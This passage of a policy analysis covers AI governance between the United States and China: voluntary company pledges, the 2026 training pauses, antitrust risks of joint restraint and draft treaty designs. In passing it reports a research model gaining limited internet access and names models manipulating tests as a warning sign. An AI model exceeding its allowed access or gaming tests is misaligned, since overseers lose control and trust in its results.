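The testing network includes the American and British institutes that examined Kimi K3, but China is not a member. Its members have run the same tests on the same models to see whether they get the same results. This is useful preparation for any treaty that required common tests, since governments could otherwise dispute whose result was right. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, and it now describes its subject as measurement, evaluation and science.

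The Declaration on AI Opportunity, which the United States launched in June 2026 at a summit of its Pax Silica partnership, has a different purpose. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). As officials described it, the declaration encourages governments to regulate lightly and places no safety duties on developers. It might help American companies abroad if the signatories did write fewer rules. But a signatory in the EU would still have to apply the AI Act, and the declaration does nothing to restrain China.

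### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry then said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

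After Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the White House announced that the US and China would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and open a channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

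A hotline between Washington and Beijing could still be valuable. If an AI system attacked a Chinese power grid from servers in Virginia, American officials would badly want to explain that they hadn't ordered it. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

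Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise would work. The promise goes further than the agreement Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It isn't clear from public reports whether the dialogue met by its November deadline.

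These talks don't burden American developers or restrain Chinese ones, so they can complement a treaty on testing or training but can't yet replace one.

### How well have companies kept their pledges?

The most careful study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. They divided the eight commitments into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%.

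Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A company with excellent security would also score zero if it disclosed nothing about it, and some secrecy is sensible. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies keep their promises than that companies break them. That uncertainty may discourage a rival from holding back as much as knowing the promises were broken.

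The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, has used a panel of outside experts to grade AI developers since 2024. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. The institute's views probably influenced what the index measures, but the ranking is plausible and doesn't favour one country, since two American companies did about as badly as the Chinese ones.

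The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and published a finished version in August. By late 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, two of which had joined after Seoul. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original sixteen, was not one of the twelve.

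Publishing a framework doesn't determine how a company will behave. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and released the first safety documentation for it weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The commitments were vague enough for both sides to make a case, and no one had the authority to decide who was right.

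Chinese companies make voluntary promises too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments on testing, security and transparency through a Chinese industry alliance. But there is no comparable public study of whether the companies have kept them.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several leading developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor doesn't have similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

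Anthropic's policy had a similar clause before OpenAI's did, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own use of them may depend on whether others adopt them.

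Meta's definition of risk has a similar effect. The test in its 2025 framework is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A model that gave terrorists the same help as a competitor's existing model might therefore not meet that test.

There is a respectable argument for clauses that make one company's safety pledge depend on what other companies do. If anyone can already download a Chinese model that explains how to make a nerve agent, strict filters on ChatGPT won't do much to stop terrorists, and they will get in the way of chemists. But these clauses also let the least careful developer influence how careful the others are, so voluntary pledges that include them won't reliably produce costly safeguards. A binding rule could help, but only if it also applied to the least careful developer.

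### The slowdowns of 2026

The companies have also held back on their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

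In its main pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In August it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error. According to Roytburg, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again.

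These pauses are evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose its place among them by waiting that long.

But delaying pretraining seems to slow the arrival of dangerous AI very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites an estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adds that this may be slightly too low. The effect is small mostly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic can still test new ideas on smaller models, so it should have better methods when pretraining starts.

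Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model for its estimates.

| Measure | AI Futures Project's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
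|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 until most office work is | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Both sets of estimates come from one model of how AI progress will accelerate, so they are not independent. They also assume the company applies the wait to every improvement. Still, they are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September he hoped pacing might provide.

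The delays are more troubling when compared with the American lead. By the general measure, the best open Chinese model is about three months behind. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up perhaps 3% of that lead, even if every American company copied it. A wait of 60 to 90 days could postpone the later milestone by more than the whole lead, if Chinese developers didn't wait too and kept up their pace. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese models at up to 6 to 12 months, which would leave more room. On either figure, it seems that American companies can restrain themselves voluntarily and still keep most of their lead mainly when the restraint achieves little.

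Lifland draws the same conclusion about strategy. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. But Amodei seems to think much more is possible within the United States. One signatory of the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally".

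### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Their colleague Jakub Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and the best models' scores have recently been improving faster.

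A perplexity limit would give companies something more precise to agree on than "safe". But Pachocki acknowledged that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, that perplexity has no clear link to particular dangers, that it misses progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one part of a larger system but worry that developers could cheat, for example by training a model never to expect the letter Z. The model's perplexity on ordinary text would then be very high, although it could be nearly as capable as before.

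Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because companies would have a strong incentive to make progress in ways the limit didn't cover.

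The exchange is encouraging in one respect, because two competitors published data that would help them agree on a measure. But they haven't agreed on a limit, and no Chinese developer has taken part. The industry is divided even in the United States, and Roytburg mentions Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as a dissenter.

### The antitrust problem

American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to hold back. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may choose to improve its products more slowly, but an agreement among rivals to do so looks much like an agreement to sell worse products.

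Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on this ground on 18 September 2026. They argue that the companies' leaders made a deal in public after Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to companies slowing down individually or asking the government for regulation.

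The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

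The plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement, and several executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily made one. But good intentions might not make an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled.

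Sharing information is much safer legally. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The same reasoning probably applies to reports of AI incidents, as long as companies don't also exchange prices or launch plans.

The companies are unlikely to get an antitrust exemption soon. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called their request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was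 "no world" in which he would agree to one.

Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that slowed the four leading companies could also protect those companies' profits. But it means the most useful kind of joint restraint seems to need permission from Congress. If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days, the companies would be obeying a law and wouldn't need an agreement with each other. The same would be true of a treaty that Congress carried out by statute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked in June for mandatory testing, so the CEO of one of the companies with the best voluntary record doesn't think voluntary measures are enough.

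### Cheap cooperation and costly restraint

Voluntary cooperation does best where a participant loses little by going first and others can see what it has done.

| Job | Cost of doing it alone | Can others check? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low, apart from embarrassment | Partly | Promising between American companies, untested between the US and China |
| Developing common tests | Low | Yes | Good among allied governments |
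| Publishing safety plans | Low | Yes | Mixed, with some companies late or absent |
| Protecting model weights | Moderate, but companies benefit too | Hardly | Unclear, because few disclose enough |
| Delaying a release | High if a rival is close | Yes | Some companies have done it alone |
| Slowing research or training | High | Hardly | A few weeks, by individual companies |

American companies already share some information about threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed an agreement on this in 2025. Voluntary sharing could go much further, as it has in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has collected more than two million reports from pilots and others. Reporting is voluntary, and regulators usually waive penalties for pilots who promptly report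 an unintentional violation. AI companies might also report more if they didn't expect each report to lead to a lawsuit.

Voluntary promises have a worse record when they are expensive to keep. The American chemical industry began a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members were reducing their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. They attributed this to the lack of real penalties, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

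Voluntary restraint between rivals can work for a while. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists around the world seem to have complied for seven months, until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. But few laboratories could do those experiments, most depended on public money, and none had a product to sell. Frontier developers have billions of dollars in annual revenue at stake, and their closest Chinese rivals haven't joined any of the slowdowns.

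## Can a treaty be written so that it does not favour rivals?

Good drafting can remove some of the dangers that opponents of a binding treaty describe. For example, a treaty can specify that its limits apply to no one until China ratifies it, and that the United States may stop complying as soon as inspectors catch China cheating. But most of these clauses would protect China in the same way, several would make an agreement harder to reach, and none would help against undetected cheating.

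### What the protective clauses cost

| Clause | Objection it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force only after China ratifies | Only American companies would be bound | China can delay the treaty indefinitely |
| Equal limits, measured the same way | Rivals would face lighter rules | The follower may refuse to stay behind |
| Trade or chip restrictions on non-parties | Outsiders would take the customers | American exporters lose sales |
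| Mutual recognition of national testing | Companies would pay for the same test several times | A lax regulator's approval counts everywhere |
| Protection of confidential information | Inspectors would learn trade secrets | Inspectors see less evidence of cheating |
| Suspension if another party cheats | The honest side would stay bound | A party can invent a violation |
| Short withdrawal period | Congress would lose control | Rivals can leave quickly too |
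| Scope confined to the most dangerous capabilities | Ordinary products would suffer | Other harms go unregulated |

A treaty between two countries takes effect only when both have ratified it. A larger treaty can take effect without a rival, but negotiators can prevent this by naming the countries that must ratify it first. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests named 44 countries and still isn't in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. An AI treaty that stalled in this way wouldn't hold back American developers, but it wouldn't make anyone safer.

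In 1997 the Senate voted to remove a condition that would have delayed American ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention until China and several hostile states had joined. China ratified on the same day as the United States anyway. For AI, a better clause might delay the treaty's limits until monitors had registered China's large data centres, since ratification alone doesn't show that a country is complying.

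Equal limits need a common measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts a training run's operations in two ways and uses the higher total, so that a developer can't lower its count by using less precise arithmetic. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. But even a perfectly measured cap can favour one side. A developer that trains on answers from a rival's model gets a more capable model from the same compute, so a cap hurts the leader more than it hurts a follower that copies the leader.

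Under mutual recognition, OpenAI could show its unreleased models only to American officials, which would remove much of the fear of spying. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a similar arrangement, in which developers must demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems won't cross shared red lines. But governments may be lenient with their own companies. Having foreign observers in the testing laboratories and repeating some tests after a model's release would help.

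Sharing tests can also be risky, because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from a Swiss security institute, predicts that governments will classify some tests while scientists standardise others for open use. A treaty could likewise require every party to test whether a model can help design a virus, without requiring anyone to publish the questions.

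### A halt to large training runs

MIRI's draft is the most detailed proposal for a cap on training and one of the strictest. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Developers could keep running their existing models but could use no more than 10^23 operations for further training. The draft would also ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

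Smaller runs, using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Inspectors from either country could therefore stop a fairly small project in the other.

Frontier developers in both countries would have to stop at once, so the American lead in months wouldn't shrink under the lead formula. But Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies would keep the better existing models and far more chips to run them on, but they couldn't use those chips to get further ahead.

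The burden would probably be heavier now than when MIRI published the draft in November 2025. Scher and colleagues warned that once existing models could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how companies trained new ones. That would require more intrusive checks and affect products already on sale.

Countries that stayed out would be at a serious disadvantage, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would normally be able to buy chips from one another. If China joined, it would therefore gain access to American chips that the United States now restricts, although Washington could still veto sales of chip-making machines. This gives China a strong reason to join, but the United States would have to abandon chip restrictions that many American opponents of AI treaties consider essential.

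The draft protects some confidential information, but it seems to give China the training code for any American run large enough to need approval. Inspectors may not take data out of a training site, and governments may not obtain each other's models without the owner's consent. However, a developer must report all its training code for a monitored run to the treaty's technical body, which must pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing.

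*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is better on this point because its agency would keep such information to itself unless it found a violation. The two versions also differ on who decides. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China initially make up the whole executive council, and a surprise inspection needs the consent of both, so either could block one on its own territory. The companion version has a council of 15 that decides most matters by majority. That council could send inspectors to China over China's objections, but it could also tighten the limits on American companies over the United States' objections.

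A country leaving MIRI's agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. For the United States, that would include the data centres that run ChatGPT and Claude, so leaving to save the American AI industry would destroy most of it. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres to stop forbidden work in any country, including another member. The United States would therefore be promising not to retaliate if China attacked American data centres within the rules. It is hard to imagine an agreement with that promise getting the 67 Senate votes it would need.

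Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this soon. They sketch a gradual route in which governments start with joint declarations, then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and test verification before any cap takes effect. American developers would give up very little in the early stages, which makes this route more promising than the full draft.

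### Brakes that depend on warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) to leave developers alone until their models show signs of danger. The United States and China would agree in advance on the warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself, or models getting better at manipulating tests. If dangerous abilities were developing faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified work.

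Wagman would confine the pact to catastrophes that neither government wants, such as losing control of an AI system or having one help someone make a biological weapon. This avoids arguments about censorship, privacy and military use. It would also leave most AI companies unaffected, since few train models that come close to posing these dangers.

Even a narrow treaty may affect a frontier developer's main products. A model that is better at programming is usually better at finding security flaws too, so a pause on hacking ability could stop a company from improving its coding assistant.

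American developers are ahead, so they would probably see the warning signs first. If a treaty required only the company whose model showed a sign to pause, Chinese developers could catch up with it before they had to pause too. If a sign anywhere required everyone to pause, the Americans would keep their lead, but Chinese companies would have to stop because of a model they had never seen, and the Chinese government would want proof that the Americans hadn't invented the danger.

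Companies would also have a reason to hide warning signs, since reporting one would stop their work. Wagman thinks independent evaluators inside the companies, which Amodei has proposed, could partly solve this problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that national AI safety institutes audit models above a compute threshold, with the power to pause development if the risk is unacceptable. Either system would need Chinese and American evaluators to accept each other's findings. Wagman doesn't expect perfect verification. The aim is to make cheating risky and expensive enough that each government prefers to comply.

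### Common testing rules and a possible pause

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on AI with China. They wanted common rules for testing advanced models and asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They also wanted "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

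Shared tests would mainly delay releases, perhaps by days or weeks, and would affect the two countries about equally if both enforced them. A mutual pause would have a much larger effect, but the letter leaves negotiators to decide how long it would last, what work it would cover and on what terms it would end. The senators also said that talks with China shouldn't delay stronger safeguards at home, so American developers could face new rules before Chinese developers had agreed to anything.

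The letter shows some support in Congress, but no Republican signed it, and the seventeen senators who did are only a quarter of the 67 a treaty would need if all senators voted. The summit led to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but no formal agreement.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, proposes a different way to enforce common standards. An international organisation would check whether each country regulated AI properly, and would certify countries rather than individual companies. Members could then ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and restrict exports of AI hardware to them. The scheme does not cover military AI. The proposal does not seem to have been revised.

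Developers in certified countries would bear the cost of meeting the standards. Because the scheme does not limit training, they would probably face only extra tests and paperwork unless members chose stricter standards. A country that left would lose its certificate and some of its trade. This penalty protects American developers from rivals in countries with lax rules, but it would also hurt American developers if the United States left.

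Aviation already works partly like this. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating, and Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States until Mexico regained the top rating in 2023. Meanwhile, American airlines could keep expanding their flights to Mexico. In this case, strict certification gave companies from the stricter country an advantage.

Another model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which reviews how well countries fight money laundering and publicly lists those that fall short. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that being on its "grey list" reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. But the FATF has never listed the United States or China. An AI organisation might find it just as hard to withdraw China's certificate. If it did withdraw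 it, Washington would have to decide whether to block the huge range of Chinese goods that AI now helps to design or make.

| Proposal | Who would be slowed | By how much | If one side leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Everyone training large models | New runs above 10^24 operations stop | It gives up its large chip clusters and may face attack |
| Wagman's pact | Developers near agreed dangers | Not at all until a warning sign appears | The other side would probably resume |
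| Senators' letter | American and Chinese developers | Probably weeks per release, or longer with a pause | Left to negotiators |
| Trager and co-authors' scheme | Civilian developers in certified countries | Depends on the standards | It loses trade with members |

### Would China accept a frozen lead?

An equal limit is fairest to the United States if it preserves American developers' lead, but that gives China a reason to refuse. A columnist in Jewish World Review argues that the challenge is to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety isn't just another name for holding their country back. That will be hard if the treaty does keep China behind.

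Washington could offer a rival something in return for pausing. In the example of Subversion from Roussel and colleagues' model, where only the leader pauses, the leader would gain 0.33 if the laggard paused too, and the laggard would lose only 0.08. Compensation worth between those amounts would leave both better off, assuming the laggard gains as much from it as the leader gives up. The model can't show what those amounts mean in chips or dollars, but it shows that the two sides could have room for a bargain.

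The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries, including China, keep their nuclear weapons. It offered the others help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament in return for not building their own. Nearly every country eventually joined, but India refused to accept the inequality and built its own bomb.

Chips are the obvious thing to offer China, but also the most dangerous, because China could keep them if it later left the treaty. Access to computing in monitored data centres outside China would be safer for the United States, which could help cut off that access after a violation. Chinese leaders would dislike depending on access that could be cut off this way.

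American politics would also make a bargain difficult. While Van Hollen and colleagues were asking for an agreement, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to chips and chip-making equipment. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical advice to an arms-control deal, and want to keep export controls out of the talks. Leaving out export controls would make the talks easier to hold but take away the most valuable thing the United States could offer.

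### Exits that also help a cheat

If China openly left a two-country treaty, American developers would be free of its limits the same day. They have far more chips than Chinese developers, so they could probably restart faster. A short withdrawal period therefore isn't much of a danger if a rival leaves openly.

Suppose a treaty stops frontier training in the United States and China while American developers are three months ahead. China secretly continues at its normal pace, and the United States finds out after two months. The damage depends on how long American developers must then wait to resume.

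| Wait after discovery | China's extra progress | American position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 1 month ahead |
| 3 months | 5 months | 2 months behind |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months behind |
| 12 months | 14 months | 11 months behind |

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. That would give members time to respond if an outsider started building one. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites, but too long to be the only remedy when a member cheats, so a treaty also needs a separate right to suspend the limits immediately. General treaty law already allows suspension after a serious breach, but normally requires at least three months' notice unless the matter is especially urgent.

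A government also has to be willing to use that right. American officials publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2014, but the United States didn't suspend its own obligations until February 2019. Hesitating for even a few months over AI could set it back more than waiting out any of the proposed notice periods except MIRI's.

The harder problem is deciding who may declare a violation. If both countries must agree, as on MIRI's proposed council, the one that cheated can block the finding. If one country can declare a violation alone, a country that wants to race can make a false accusation and start training. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed the veto problem by having UN sanctions return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China couldn't block their return. Britain, France and Germany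 used this procedure in 2025.

An AI treaty could let its limits lapse 30 days after a complaint unless the United States and China both voted to keep them. This would prevent China from vetoing an end to the limits, but it would also let either country escape them in 30 days by making a false complaint. Requiring the accuser to show its evidence to neutral inspectors would discourage false complaints, though it might also expose the spies or satellites that had detected real cheating.

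The treaty must also have some way to end even if nobody cheats. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, and loosening its main rules would need China's consent. Finke instead recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. A fixed period would reassure American companies that the limits weren't permanent. But both American and Chinese companies could spend that time building data centres to use once training became legal again.
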